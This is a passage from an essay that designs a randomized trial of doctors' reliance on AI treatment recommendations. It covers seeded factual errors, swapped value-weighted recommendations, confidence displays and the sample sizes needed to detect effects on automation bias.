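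*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments on reliance support this concern. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, most participants knew that the AI made mistakes and still followed it on many of the samples it got wrong. An organisation could therefore make its reviewers aware of automation bias without reducing it much.

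### A trial that could answer the question

A trial could randomly assign doctors to four groups. All would see the software's recommendation and each option's scores. One group would see nothing more, a second would also see the software's factual confidence, a third would see the value conflict, and the fourth would see both. The doctors would not record a first choice or state a priority, because those steps could themselves reduce rubber-stamping and hide the effect of the display. A later trial could add them.

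Each doctor might review 100 cases, with the same total time in every group:

- Ten would contain a seeded factual error, such as a survival estimate that contradicts the patient's test results. These cases would measure error detection.
- Ten would involve a value conflict, with swapped recommendations. For the same patient, half the doctors in each group would see A recommended and half would see B.
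- The other 80 would be ordinary cases, which would show how often doctors reject sound recommendations.

The researchers could swap the recommendation without giving false information about the treatments. Software that gives survival a weight of 65% recommends A, and software that gives it 55% recommends B. Both weights are within the committee's range, and the scores stay the same.

In half of the conflict cases, the notes should record what the patient wants. A doctor who reads that a patient would not trade quality of life for two more years should choose B, whichever option the AI recommends. This gives researchers something close to a right answer on a question of values. The other conflict cases would show how much doctors defer to the AI when the notes don't record the patient's wishes.

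If the recommendations come with reasons, the researchers should vary the reasons independently. Park and colleagues wrote four replies to each dilemma, pairing each of two recommendations with each of two values. They asked 42 people who didn't know the intended labels to identify the recommendation and the value in each reply, and required at least 85% accuracy on both. A similar check would show whether doctors can tell which priority the reasons on a screen reflect.

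Any sources on the screen should be the same in every group, because their effect on reliance could easily be large enough to hide the effect of the display. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model. When the model's answer had a supporting citation, the share of right advice that physicians adopted rose from 34% to 77%, but the share of wrong advice they resisted fell from 92% to 35%.

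Now suppose that doctors catch 40% of the seeded errors without a display and the researchers want to be able to detect an increase to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of seeded cases in each of the compared groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45] / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170.

This assumes that every case is independent. In practice, a careful doctor will tend to catch many errors and a careless one few, so ten cases from one doctor provide less information than one case from each of ten doctors. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of seeded cases per doctor and ρ is the correlation between the results of the same doctor. With ρ = 0.1, the requirements are:

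| Seeded cases per doctor | Seeded cases per compared group | Doctors per compared group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 238 | 48 |
| 10 | 323 | 33 |
| 20 | 493 | 25 |

Ten seeded cases per doctor is a reasonable compromise. Using 20 would reduce each group by only eight doctors, and that many errors could make the doctors unusually suspicious. Even ten errors in 100 cases is a high rate if the real software is wrong 2% of the time, but the trial has to plant errors because accurate software makes too few on its own to measure. The software's accuracy also makes its errors easier to overlook, as *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out about medical advice from language models.

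Four groups of 17 doctors, or 68 in total, would be enough to measure the average effect of each display. Researchers can compare the two groups that saw the value conflict with the two that didn't, and do the same for factual confidence, so each group doesn't need 33 doctors. Testing whether one display works better alongside the other would take about four times as many doctors, even if its effects with and without the other also differed by 15 points.

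The swapped cases need a separate sample-size calculation. Suppose that without the value display, the two approval rates are 85% and 75%, as in the earlier swap-test example, so 60% of decisions depend on the recommendation. If the display lowers the approval rates to 75% and 65%, that share falls to 40%. Detecting this change would take about 290 decisions per group if all decisions were independent. The 34 doctors in each group would make 340 decisions, which leaves only a small margin for differences in how much individual doctors defer.

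The value display would succeed if doctors deferred to the AI clearly less often on the swapped cases and made more choices that matched the patients' recorded wishes. They would also need to catch at least as many factual errors as before and reject no more of the sound recommendations. If doctors deferred less but their choices matched patients' wishes no better, the display might only have made them more inclined to disagree with the AI. If they spent longer on the conflict cases and caught fewer factual errors elsewhere, the hospital would have to decide whether the closer attention to conflicts justified the missed errors.

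The researchers should put the seeded and swapped cases in random order and run the trial over several weeks. Doctors may become less vigilant with repetition, as Anthropic's testers did, so a display that works in the first hour may have little effect by the end of the month.
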